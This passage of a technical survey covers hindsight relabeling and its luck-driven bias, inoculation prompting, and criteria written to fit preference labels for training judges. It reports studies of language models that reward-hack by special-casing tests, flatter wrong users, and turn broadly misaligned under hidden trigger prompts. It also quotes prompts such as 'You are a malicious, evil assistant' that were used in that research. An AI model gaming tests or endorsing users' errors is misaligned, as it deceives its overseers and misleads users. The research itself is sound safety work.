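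The four methods check different things. HER computes the new goal from a measured state, and Hindsight Instruction Relabeling uses an answer key, so their new labels are certainly true of the attempt. AgentHER's check shows that two models agree that the same record satisfies the new request. This check takes little compute and needs no further runs, but it fails when both models miss the same thing.

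In BREW, the task is written backward, but the agent must then complete it in a new run to pass. A pass is stronger evidence than agreement about how to label an old run, provided the grader can reliably judge attempts at a task that a model has just invented.

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies relabeling to robots that take instructions in words. A vision-language model describes what the robot did in a video of a failed attempt, and this description becomes the new instruction. A separate query to the model then checks whether attempts complete the new instruction. "Unsure" is an allowed answer, so a description that doesn't match the behavior earns little or no reward.

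### How luck comes to look like skill

Even a perfect check only shows that an attempt reached its new goal, not that the same actions would usually reach it. For example, a lottery winner got rich by buying a ticket, but most people who buy tickets don't.

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. A gamble reaches goal A 10 percent of the time and ends up somewhere else otherwise. A safe action always reaches A. The agent has been aiming at various goals, and 90 percent of its attempts were gambles. Out of 1,000 attempts, the ones that reached A look like this:

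| Action | Attempts | Reached A | Share of all attempts that reached A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 900 | 90 | 47% |
| Safe action | 100 | 100 | 53% |

Relabeling stores all 190 of these attempts as examples of how to reach A. A model that imitates them gambles 47 percent of the time when asked for A. It succeeds in 0.47 × 0.10 + 0.53 × 1.00 of its attempts, or about 57 percent, although it could succeed every time by never gambling.

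Relabeling removes the other 810 gambles from the data about A. Each one becomes an example of how to reach the place where it ended up, so none counts as evidence against gambling as a way to reach A.

Bayes' rule shows where the error comes from. The share of action a among the attempts that reached A is

p(a | A) = p(a) · p(A | a) / p(A)

The best action for reaching outcome A is the one with the highest p(A | a), the chance that action a leads to A. Imitation copies p(a | A), which also depends on p(a), how often the action appeared in the data. More data of the same kind won't correct this, because the proportions stay the same.

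*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that labeling each past run with its score and then asking the model for a high score can fail when scores depend on luck. In the paper's gambling task, one action always earns 1 point and two others earn random amounts. The model trained this way averaged −0.02 points because it kept copying gambles that had happened to score well.

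They also proved when this kind of imitation can reliably reach a goal, given unlimited data. The condition is that once we know the actions in a run, learning that it reached the goal must give us no further information about how chance events turned out. The gamble breaks this condition because it reaches A 10 percent of the time overall but 100 percent of the time among the attempts labeled A.

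Their remedy, ESPER, groups runs so that a run's group does not depend on luck, then labels each run with its group's average score. In the example above, every gamble, even a lucky one, would get the label 0.1, and every safe action would get 1. A request for 1 would then produce the safe action. ESPER averaged the full 1 point in the gambling task. In Connect Four against an opponent that moves partly at random, it scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.80 for the uncorrected method.

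Collecting new data can help too. If the imitator makes a new set of attempts, all aimed at A, and trains on the ones that succeed, gambles make up only about 8 percent of its examples and its success rate rises to about 93 percent. But *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) points to counterexamples in which repeated rounds of such training go wrong when outcomes depend on chance.

### When the bias disappears, and how to correct it

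The calculation above is about imitation, while HER learns values. An environment is deterministic if the current state and action fully determine the next state, and stochastic if chance also plays a part. Blier and Ollivier (2021) proved in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* that HER is unbiased in any deterministic environment where every target state is reachable from every starting state. Unbiased here means that once the estimates of Q are correct, further training leaves them unchanged on average.

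An experiment on the stochastic case added an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there permanently. The action is a terrible way to reach any particular state. But whenever the agent uses it, relabeling makes the state it lands in the goal, so the action appears to have led straight there. HER therefore overestimates the action's value for every goal, and in the experiment it learned to choose the action every time.

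*USHER* (Schramm, Deng and colleagues, 2022) calls this survivorship bias. If an accident can keep a robot from reaching a place, that place becomes a hindsight goal only in attempts where the accident didn't happen. HER also keeps some steps with their original goals, including steps from failed attempts, but it typically uses four or eight hindsight goals for each original one.

USHER corrects the bias by reweighting stored steps. Let s′ be the state that follows action a in state s, and let f be the chance that relabeling will later pick g as the goal. Among relabeled steps, s′ appears too often by a factor of f(g | s′) / f(g | s, a), so USHER weights each step by the inverse. In the example above, the chance of reaching A is 0.1 before the gamble and 1 after it succeeds. A successful gamble therefore counts as a tenth of an example, while a safe action still counts in full.

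Weights can't restore attempts that are missing from the data, such as the gambles that never reached A, so Schramm and colleagues add some goals drawn at random, which brings failures back in. They estimate f with a neural network and limit how large or small the weights can get.

In a driving simulation, HER learned to run a red light, while USHER learned to wait. A simulated robot that threw a ball in unpredictable wind hit its target 75 percent of the time with USHER and 55 percent with HER. On robot-arm tasks without such randomness, the two did equally well, as expected from Blier and Ollivier's result. USHER needs about 2.5 times as many neural-network evaluations per update, and its guarantee doesn't cover environments with hidden information.

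*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) applies a related correction to language agents. A model scores each action the agent took, first in its original context and then with the final outcome added. The method divides the second score by the first and uses the result to weight the reward. In the example, the true ratios would be 0.47/0.90 for the gamble and 0.53/0.10 for the safe action. The safe action's ratio is ten times the gamble's, as is its success rate, so the ratio removes the effect of how often the agent used each action.

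But a language model's scores only approximate these probabilities, and Chakrabarti and Indurthi say the weights measure relevance rather than causal contribution. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their method completed 96.4 percent of the household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. This was 5.5 points more than GiGPO, the method it builds on. They took the GiGPO figure from another paper and changed several things at once, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of this correction alone.

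### Which kind of task does a language agent face?

Some agent tasks are close to deterministic. Editing a spreadsheet, running a program on fixed input, and searching a stored copy of a website all give the same result when the agent repeats the same steps from the same starting point. If a run on such a task actually achieved its new goal, the same actions will achieve it again, though perhaps with more steps than necessary.

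Tasks that involve other people or live services are stochastic. Paster and colleagues give conversation as an example. An agent that asks a shop for a refund without a receipt may succeed once in ten tries, and relabeling would store that success as a good way to get a refund. Online tools can also fail at random. Tool errors made up 25 percent of the failures in Ding's ToolBench data, where the agent depends on remote services, but only 4 percent on WebArena.

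Hidden information has much the same effect as chance. An agent may correctly guess where a file is. That guess will work every time on that computer, but guessing won't work on the next one. Similarly, a lucky "(C)" on a multiple-choice question remains correct for that question but doesn't show how to answer others.

AgentHER's two judges can't detect this kind of luck because both examine the same single run. BREW's new run helps only in part. If the agent in the example tried again with the same habits and developers kept only the runs that passed, 47 percent of those runs would still be gambles. BREW also keeps the failed runs as warnings, which at least preserves the evidence against gambling.

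If developers can reset the environment, they could instead repeat the original actions and keep only the runs that succeed again. If the outcomes are independent, about 9 of the 90 lucky gambles would pass, along with all 100 safe actions. Gambles would then make up about 8 percent of the examples for A, and each further repetition would remove about nine tenths of the remaining gambles. Repetition wouldn't filter out the lucky file guess, which succeeds every time on the same computer, unless developers changed the file's location between runs.

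## What does a model learn when the instruction is rewritten to ask for its bad behavior?

Hindsight relabeling rewrites an instruction so that a model can learn from an attempt that missed its goal. Inoculation prompting also changes the instruction, but does so to keep a model from picking up a bad habit. Developers take training responses that show an unwanted trait and add an instruction that asks for that trait. When people later use the model without the added instruction, it usually shows the trait less often than it would after ordinary training on the same responses.

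Two groups introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025, and they adopted a shared name after finding that they were testing the same idea. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) illustrates the technique with Python problems. Each problem comes with one test, and every training response cheats by returning the value that the test expects. This is an example of reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task. The researchers added an instruction to each problem, such as a request for code that passes the given test and fails on all other inputs. A training pair (x, y) becomes (x′, y), with a new instruction and the old response. This is a simple kind of backward generation, in which a person writes one instruction for the whole dataset.

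A small Qwen model trained only on cheating responses cheated less and solved more problems if the training data included an instruction to cheat. With two of the four such instructions, it even did better than before training. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating responses. Four unrelated instructions, such as one not to write any C#, worked much less well, so a difference in wording between training and use doesn't alone explain the result.

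### Reviews, insults and flattery

The other three main experiments also changed the instruction after the responses existed. In one, a Llama model learned to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Wichers and colleagues selected the training reviews so that every review mentioning ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4 and every other review had a lower one, then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. Stating the pattern in the training instruction recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary training lost. Naming food or shoe size instead of ambiance helped much less.

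Another model learned from Reddit replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Four of five training instructions that asked for nasty replies made the model's own replies less toxic than the common alternative of training as usual and adding a safety instruction only when the model is used. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would "trigger a moderation API," did not work.

The last experiment tested sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user who is wrong. In the training data, the user proposes an answer to a math problem, and the response praises the user and confirms the answer. The user's answer is always correct, so the data don't show whether the model should agree because the answer is correct or because the user gave it. Most instructions stating that the user was right made the model less likely to endorse wrong answers later, but the wording mattered a great deal. "Behave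 as if the above solution is correct" worked well, and changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it far less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced the praise but not the agreement.

Users need a model to correct their wrong answers as well as endorse fewer of them. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) reports that inoculation rarely led models to correct the user on a version of this math test rebuilt to rule out shortcuts.

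### Separating traits that occur together

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. During training, they placed an instruction before each conversation, called a system prompt, that said "You always speak in Spanish." When they tested the trained model without this prompt, it answered new questions in English and often in capitals, although the training data contained no capitalized English. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

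They also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced this general bad behavior for three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and odd tastes such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. But the models kept the narrow habits and still wrote insecure code without the prompt.

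The best evidence that the prompt's meaning matters comes from comparison with a placebo. One effective prompt told the model that its code often has a subtle error. A nearly identical placebo, which said that users often ask for code, gave no protection. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found that prompts asking for the trait worked better than placebos. In three 6.9-billion-parameter models, a strong prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7 percent to 0.2–0.3 percent.

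Tan and colleagues added their system prompts to finished responses, and in one experiment this partly restored the instruction used to generate them. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write some 30,000 lists of numbers. A model trained on the lists, without that instruction, named the owl as its favorite animal 25 percent of the time, up from 10. Adding a prompt about either loving or hating owls during training prevented the change, but a prompt about loving birds did not. In this case the word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the prompt's meaning.

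### Why asking for a trait can keep it out

If the prompt already makes Spanish likely, training on a Spanish response written in capital letters does little to change the model's default language. The capitals are still unexpected, so the model learns to use them.

Tan and colleagues tested this explanation with two invented characters. They first trained a model to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob." They then trained it on German responses under the Alice prompt, and it still spoke Spanish under the Bob prompt. When they used a generic assistant prompt in the second stage instead, the model switched to German under the Bob prompt. If the model had skipped the first stage, using the Alice prompt did not stop German from spreading to other prompts, so the prompt's effect depended on what the model already associated with Alice. The effect was weaker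 in another version, in which Alice wrote in capitals.

Wichers and colleagues put the idea into a formula. Let b be the strength of a trait in the starting model under a neutral prompt, e its strength in that model under the inoculation prompt, and t its strength in the training responses. If training under the inoculation prompt brings the model fully to t, the trait's strength under the neutral prompt becomes

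b + k(t − e)

Here k is the share of the change that carries over from the inoculation prompt to the neutral one. Suppose the trait starts at b = 10, the training responses show it at t = 80, and k = 1. If the inoculation prompt has no effect on the starting model, e, the trait level under that prompt, is also 10, and training raises the trait to 80, as it would ordinarily. If the prompt raises e to 60, the trait rises only 20 points, to 30. If e is 80, the prompted model already matches the training responses, so the trait stays at 10. If e is 90, the prompted model shows the trait more strongly than the training responses do, and training lowers the trait to 0.

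The last case resembles an explanation of the method that a member of the project gave in an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*. The original theory was that asking for the behavior keeps the model obedient, since it is doing as told. The later view is that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the data, so training doesn't strengthen its tendency to cheat.

### How well the formula fits

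The formula predicts that prompts that elicit the trait more strongly before training will protect better. The correlation between elicitation and protection was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for Reddit, and 0.57 for both sycophancy and a larger model's Python code. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation between prompts. These figures also include neutral and unrelated prompts, so they partly reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant instructions. Still, a developer can measure elicitation without training anything, and so discard bad candidates with little compute.

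Wichers and colleagues tested the formula more directly with GPT-4.1 mini. The model first wrote responses to requests for two traits, such as playfulness and brevity. The researchers then replaced each request with one for brevity alone and trained the model on the result. It became playful but not brief. But when the traits were empathy and playfulness, training with requests for playfulness alone kept the model from learning either. Playful responses tend to be empathetic too, so the request already accounted for much of the empathy. Across 32 measurements, k was close to 1, falling slightly for large changes.

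The Python experiment fits less well. None of the prompts made the starting Qwen model cheat, so they should have given no protection if k were near 1, yet they did. A low k could explain this, because the model would then have learned to cheat mainly when the instruction was present.

### When the trait stays behind the prompt

Riché and Warncke call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026). When the same prompt is used throughout training, even an arbitrary one, the learned trait may not appear once the prompt is removed. If k were 0 in the formula, any prompt would look like a perfect inoculation, but wanted traits wouldn't carry over either. Varying the wording of the inoculation prompt brought back some wanted traits, and often unwanted ones too. Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of inoculation's effect comes from conditionalization,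 and the amount seems to vary widely between experiments. The failed placebo suggests that it was small for the insecure code.

Inoculated models can still show the trait under other prompts. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You are evil" brought back broad misalignment in models trained on inoculated insecure code, and, more surprisingly, so did "You write secure code." *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found similar hidden triggers after inoculation, after diluting the bad data with good data, and after follow-up training on good data. Standard tests can miss such triggers, which are hard to list in advance. In two of the six models Wichers and colleagues examined, inoculation also made the model more likely to misbehave when asked.

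### Replacing the prompt with removable weights

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) induce the unwanted trait without a prompt. They first train an adapter, a small set of added weights, on examples of that trait alone. They then freeze it and train a second adapter alongside it on data with both wanted and unwanted traits. After training, they remove the first adapter and keep only the second. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. The method uses no instruction that permits the model to misbehave, so permission can't be necessary for this kind of protection.

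The method also works for traits that no prompt can elicit. In one experiment, every training response was French text encoded with a cipher the model couldn't yet use. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With the adapters, the model learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training included no unencoded French words.

Riché and colleagues then looked for unintended triggers in three experiments. After inoculation prompting, the unwanted trait returned under prompts such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" and "You are a surprising, mysterious assistant." The basic adapter created no new triggers of this kind, and an automated search found none either. But it preserved the wanted traits less well than inoculation prompting did. Two variants preserved them better but suppressed unwanted traits less and created more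 triggers. The averages over nine experiments have wide margins of error, so the size of the overall advantage is unclear.

### Showing the model what to do without the prompt

Ordinary inoculation attaches the inoculation prompt to every example, so the data never show how to respond without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) add examples without the prompt, using a method called stratified inoculation. They start with finished responses and set aside 5 percent as clean examples, which show the wanted trait but not the unwanted one. They give these varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait, including some that forbid it. The rest get the inoculation prompt. The clean examples are repeated until they make up a quarter of the training data.

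The table gives the average strength of the unwanted trait, from 0 to 100, under an ordinary assistant prompt. The first three methods had the same 5 percent of clean examples. The last had only clean examples, and 20 times as many of them.

| Wanted trait / unwanted trait | Ordinary training | Inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-introduction / sycophancy | 69.2 | 47.1 | 22.9 | 20.9 |
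| French / all capitals | 83.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Stated confidence / poetic style | 67.4 | 16.4 | 11.4 | 19.6 |
| Historical context / dangerous sports advice | 81.8 | 58.3 | 22.5 | 26.7 |
| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 89.9 | 76.7 | 17.4 | 4.8 |
| Conditional guidance / dangerous medical advice | 94.7 | 73.3 | 22.9 | 18.1 |

Ordinary inoculation worked well for style but poorly for harmful advice. It also weakened some desirable traits. The score for stating confidence fell from 83.4 to 67.9, and stratified inoculation brought it back to 81.0. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less than pairing them with other prompts, so the contrast between prompts contributed to the gain.

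Some of the unwanted trait still leaked into responses to prompts that didn't ask for it. Averaged over several kinds of these prompts, harmful financial advice scored 28.6 after stratified inoculation, compared with 79.1 after ordinary inoculation and 3.9 after training on clean data. Leakage was worst for prompts structured like the inoculation prompt, such as "You give thorough financial advice." Mistakenly including bad responses in the clean data increased leakage considerably, while giving the inoculation prompt to good responses did little harm.

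### Use in a frontier lab's training

The clearest evidence from frontier-model training comes from a 2025 test of inoculation by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. According to Riché and colleagues, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 percent in production reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that the method can work in realistic training, but it doesn't show that any particular released model depends on it.

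In this kind of training, the model receives the inoculation prompt before it responds, so the data are forward-generated. The prompt can then lead the model to try more ways to cheat, which is the behavior it is meant to contain. An alternative is to generate responses under the normal prompt and add the inoculation prompt only for the training update. Tan and colleagues cite work by Azarbal and colleagues in which a related method, recontextualization, reduced attempts to game the task.

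Mallen points out in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general prompts worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while Wichers and colleagues needed quite specific ones when training on fixed responses. This may be partly because of when the responses are written. In reinforcement learning, the model responds after seeing the prompt, so any cheating it does in response to a general prompt is already likely under that prompt. With a fixed response, the prompt has to make somebody else's way of cheating likely.

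### Labeling the evaluator instead

Developers can also tell the model how they will judge its response. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training example with a description of the evaluator, then use a label for a better evaluator at deployment. They choose the label before the response exists, so this is forward generation.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote politically slanted responses for four editorial viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative. A Llama model trained on these responses with matching labels was then given a new label, "UNBIASED." It treated opposing political requests even-handedly 64.8 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent for a model trained without labels and 49.4 percent for one trained with shuffled labels. The original Llama model scored 82.0 percent with the same label, so labeling undid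 only part of the damage from the slanted data.

The other experiment used reinforcement learning on addition problems. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a user's wrong answer and s points for endorsing it, with s drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 1.5. Without knowing s, the model would earn 1 point on average either way, so it had no reason to check the sum. A label gave the value of s as a "suggestibility level." When used with a label of 0 percent, the model endorsed 21.6 percent of wrong answers, compared with about 48 percent for models trained without labels or with shuffled ones. The 21.6 percent is an average over nine runs, of which the method worked in six and failed in three.

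The test label was lower than any in training, but about half the training examples already had an s below 1, where rejecting wrong answers earned more reward. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that the model used the label than that a model can meet a stricter standard than any it trained under.

In both experiments, shuffled labels worked no better than no labels, since they didn't help the model predict the right response or the reward. The inoculation experiments show that an instruction can help the model predict a response even if it was written afterward. But a model may respond to more than the instruction's meaning, as when "You write secure code" triggered misalignment. A criterion written to fit a verdict could likewise influence a judge through a keyword or familiar phrasing, even if the judge doesn't apply the standard it describes.

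## How are criteria written to fit a fixed preference, and what can they teach?

To train a judge on existing preference pairs, several methods show a language model both responses and the label, then have it write criteria that favor the preferred response. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls such rubrics "comparative-discriminative" because they are meant to tell candidate responses apart.

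What a judge learns from criteria written to fit a fixed preference depends on what else in the pair predicts the verdict and on which criteria the developers discard before training.

### From a ranking to a rubric

In OpenRubrics, Liu and colleagues collected preference pairs from public datasets, but some of the labels came from reward models rather than people. For science and medical questions, several models wrote answers, two reward models ranked them, and the best and worst answers formed a pair. The rubric for such a pair explains a ranking that, like a human label, came without reasons.

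The method then works as follows:

1. A language model receives the prompt, both responses and the label. It lists every explicit requirement in the prompt, such as a length limit, as a "hard rule."
2. It notes specific reasons why the winner is better, for instance that the winner correctly calls Zeus a myth.
3. It turns each reason into a general "principle" that could apply to any response. The instructions forbid principles that mention particular names, facts or topics.
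4. A model receives the prompt, the rubric and both responses, but not the label. It explains which response is better and picks a winner. If the pick doesn't match the label, the researchers drop the rubric. This is the consistency filter.
5. The researchers train two models on what remains. The rubric generator learns to write the rubric from the prompt alone. The judge receives the prompt, both responses and the rubric, and learns to produce the explanation and verdict from step 4.

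Only the principles are written backward from the preference label. Hard rules come from the prompt, so a model could write them without seeing any response. The judge's training explanations also come from a model that hadn't seen the label. The label still affects these explanations, because the rubric's writer saw it and the filter removed every explanation whose verdict disagreed with the label.

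When a prompt has more than two ranked responses, a rubric must order at least half of the possible pairs correctly, and the researchers keep only the pairs it orders correctly. This is a low bar, since four responses make six pairs, and coin flips would order at least three of them correctly about two thirds of the time.

Liu and colleagues describe the filter as the same model prompted a second time, but their settings list GPT-4.1-Mini as the rubric writer and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the judge. The discrepancy matters because the filter depends on the judging model's tendencies.

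In use, the rubric generator receives only the prompt. One test prompt is a request for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. The generator produces three hard rules, including the paragraph limit, and five principles, such as using original expressions and avoiding unnecessary elaboration. The judge rejects the longer response because it breaks the paragraph limit.

A generator that isn't given the responses can't write criteria to suit one of them. But it also has no information about what made a particular response win, so it learns which qualities tend to win for prompts of that kind. If most winning explanations in the training data were detailed, its criteria will mostly favor detail. Liu and colleagues also run it at temperature zero, which makes it always pick the most probable next token, so unusual criteria are unlikely to appear.

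### What the trained judge gained

The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 70.1 percent over ten test sets. The same Qwen model without this training, prompted to write a rubric and then judge by it, averaged 57.7. The paper's headline gain of 8.4 points is over the best competing judge of similar size, which averaged 61.7.

Two test sets account for more than half of the improvement over the untrained model. Accuracy rose from 8.1 to 34.4 percent on the set about precise instructions and from 44.0 to 82.2 percent on the set about staying on topic. Accuracy rose by only 1.8 points on the chat portion of RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle differences in content.

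Liu and colleagues credit contrastive rubric writing and the filter for the gain. But the trained model, unlike the untrained one, had also learned from the output of stronger models. When those stronger models wrote a rubric and then judged, they averaged 71.3 percent, barely more than the trained model. The gain may therefore come mostly from imitating a better judge. Isolating the filter's effect would require training another copy of the model on unfiltered rubrics, and isolating the benefit of seeing the label would require training a copy on rubrics that GPT-4.1-Mini wrote from the prompt alone. Liu and colleagues report neither comparison.

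In the results for the stronger models, rubrics helped most where the prompt stated requirements that a judge could overlook, and hard rules account for the gain in those cases. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite averaged 64.9 percent without a rubric. Adding one raised its accuracy on precise instructions from 13.2 to 42.5 percent but lowered it on ordinary chat from 89.6 to 79.6 percent.

The trained judge also helped train other models. When it picked the winning responses for further training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that model's IFEval score rose from 77.3 to 79.5. Training on picks by two conventional reward models lowered the score to 76.0.

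Liu and colleagues warn that their rubrics may still carry biases from the models and datasets used to create them, particularly on subjective or culturally sensitive topics. They also tested only comparisons between two responses, and trained other models only on fixed preference data, not in a live reinforcement learning loop.

### Diagnosing each response before writing the criteria

In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that rubrics written in one step are too long and too generic. Most of the existing rubrics they examined had at least seven criteria. When they deleted a few criteria at random from each training example and retrained the judge, its accuracy stayed within 0.42 points of 95.65 percent.

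They conclude that many of the criteria were redundant. That is plausible, but a judge that hardly used the rubric would give the same result. Deleting or reversing the whole rubric would help distinguish the two explanations.

CDRRM, a proposed alternative, first has a model examine each of the two responses separately. The model chooses relevant dimensions from a list that includes accuracy, completeness and safety. For every strength or fault it finds, it has to quote the response and cite the requirement in the prompt that makes that strength or fault relevant. A second step turns the two assessments into a short rubric, and a consistency filter drops rubrics that don't lead a judge to the preference label.

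The instructions for the second step tell the model not to assume from any label which response is better. But their output template already gives "A" as the expected winner. If the winning response always appears as A, the template reveals the label to the model.

With an untrained Qwen3-8B as judge, accuracy averaged over three benchmarks was:

| Setup | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 76.4 |
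| Generator trained on rubrics written in one step | 79.0 |
| Generator trained on rubrics written from diagnoses | 85.8 |

This comparison isolates the effect of the diagnoses, which added 6.8 points, but not the effect of the filter. Training needed few examples. A generator trained on 1,000 scored 85.6, and one trained on 12,000 scored 86.0. So training may mostly teach the generator what a useful rubric looks like, which a capable model can learn quickly.

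CDRRM's generator also sees both responses when in use, but no label. It can therefore write a rule about a fault that nobody would anticipate from the prompt, such as an answer that stops mid-sentence. But it could also favor one response for some other reason and write criteria to suit it. Even if the judge then applied those criteria perfectly, the generator would already have determined the result.

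In one example from Liu, Yan and colleagues, the judge gives a false reason for a correct verdict. The question is whether JavaScript is a front-end language, which runs in the browser, or a back-end language, which runs on the server. The winning answer explains in one short paragraph that it is mainly front-end but can do both. The losing answer is longer, has headings, and breaks off mid-sentence. CDRRM's rubric requires a complete answer and a clear conclusion about JavaScript's two roles, and the judge finds that the longer answer lacks both. The longer answer is incomplete, but its last paragraph starts with "In summary" and covers both roles. The shorter answer has no separate conclusion, so the rule about conclusions, applied properly, would have favored the longer one.

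### Rewriting a criterion until it fits

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses backward-written criteria to compare images. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, receives a prompt, two images and a label marking the preferred image, and writes a rubric to explain the preference. A separate call checks whether the rubric leads to the known winner. If it doesn't, the model gets criticism from the check and rewrites the rubric, up to five times. About 87 percent of rubrics pass without rewriting, and the researchers discard fewer than 4 percent.

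There is no figure to compare with the 87 percent for the same pairs without a rubric. If the checking model would have picked the right image for most of them anyway, passing is weak evidence of the rubric's quality.

A model next merges all the verified rubrics into one for the whole task, which makes the criteria harder to tailor to individual pairs. The text-to-image version has ten themes, including lighting, anatomy and legible text. The researchers built their rubrics from as few as 100 preference pairs and used them unchanged on new images.

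The merged rubric improved every judge on every benchmark, by 1.7 to 6.3 points. Rubrics also transferred between models. In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.9 percent without a rubric, 77.5 with one from the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, 78.3 with one from GPT-5 and 79.2 with its own. So at least some of the benefit comes from criteria that models other than the rubric's writer can use.

The judges' verdicts still depended heavily on the order of the images. Gemini scored 91.7 percent with the images in their original order and 61.5 percent when the researchers swapped them. With the merged rubric, which has ten themes of explicit criteria, it scored 92.2 and 64.4 percent, so the gap shrank only from 30.2 points to 27.8.

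Adding human-curated examples with written reasons to the rubric-writing prompt helped much more. The gap fell to 8.9 points, and average accuracy rose from 78.3 to 90.8 percent. These examples came from the training portion of each benchmark, so they also added labels from the same source as the test, and the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the reasons.

The researchers also used the judge's verdicts as rewards for training an image generator. The generator's score on GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear in a picture, rose from 0.66 to 0.80 when the judge used the rubric and to 0.77 when it did not.

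### Compressing many preferences into a few principles

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, want to explain a whole dataset with a short list of principles. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write principles and a model labels responses according to them. Here the labels come first, and the method looks for a list c of at most n principles that maximizes

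agreement(original labels, labels a model gives when it follows c)

A model reads each pair and its label and proposes principles such as "select the more polite output." The researchers group similar principles and keep one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, choosing one response or marking the principle as irrelevant. The researchers discard principles that are relevant to fewer than 10 percent of pairs or that get more labels wrong than right, then keep the n that perform best.

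This filter tests each principle on pairs other than the one it was generated from, unlike the filter in OpenRubrics. Removing the testing and filtering hurt performance more than any other change to the method. When the labels went against the model's usual preferences, the unfiltered principles did no better than chance. Of the methods covered here, this one comes closest to measuring what a filter contributes, though its filter works across the whole dataset. The filter also favors common preferences. If a minority of users want brevity, a principle favoring brevity is discarded when it gets most other pairs wrong, even though it is true of those users.

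Findeis and colleagues call the result a "lossy," non-unique compression of the data. Different lists can reproduce the labels equally well, so a list that does so doesn't show how the labelers decided. For example, they tested the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" on 5,115 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. It applied to 97 percent of the pairs and matched the human choice in 57 percent of those. The labelers presumably didn't set out to reward excessive length. They may have wanted thorough answers, which tend to be long, or length may have swayed them without their noticing.

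A single label leaves even more undetermined. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that scores on each criterion determine which response wins, but can't be worked out from the winner alone. If a rubric has three yes-or-no criteria of equal weight, two responses can meet or miss them in 64 combinations, and response A wins in 22. Learning that A won rules out the other 42 but doesn't show which of the 22 occurred.

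The four methods differ in how far the criterion has moved from the pair that produced it by the time a judge uses it:

| Method | What happens if a criterion doesn't reproduce the label | Criteria used on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics | Discarded | A new rubric, written from the prompt |
| CDRRM | Discarded | A new rubric, written from the prompt and both responses |
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | Rewritten up to five times, then discarded | One merged rubric for the task |
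| *Inverse Constitutional AI* | Counts against the principle's overall record | One short list for the dataset |

### Three ways to get the same labels right

As in the autumn leaves example, a judge that sees each pair of replies with only one statement can get the label right by applying the statement, or by ignoring it and picking its default, the reply it would have picked anyway. It can also infer the label from the statement's wording. For example, if the statement repeats a phrase that occurs in only one reply, the judge can match the words without assessing either reply.

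OpenRubrics' ban on particular names and topics should make it harder to pick the preferred response by matching words, but some clues remain. For example, a principle about avoiding unnecessary elaboration still points to the shorter response.

A judge can predict the label by applying the criterion, by reading the answer from the criterion's wording, or by ignoring the criterion and following its default preference. All three strategies work when the label agrees with the default. Such a pair does little to make the judge use the criterion, because becoming more confident in the default lowers the training loss just as well. If the judge prefers the long reply by default but the label favors the short one, more confidence in the default raises the loss. The judge then has to use the criterion, either by applying it or by reading the answer from its wording. So only pairs that contradict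 the default penalize ignoring the criterion, and even they don't show that the judge applies it.

In an intermediate case, the judge has no clear default between the two responses, and the criterion can decide which one it picks. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) focuses on pairs that are close to tied, where judges that write their own rubrics tend to fail.

Developers can estimate how much a criterion adds to what a judge could already guess. *RubricOpt* (2026), which keeps the pairs and labels fixed and revises only the rubric's text, gives each response a score z on each factor, such as detail. It computes

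Δz = z(winner) − z(loser)

and measures how often the sign of Δz agrees with the label. If the more detailed response wins in 80 percent of a dataset's pairs, a statement that the user wants detail mostly repeats what a judge would guess after seeing enough of the data. The statements that ask for something else carry more information.

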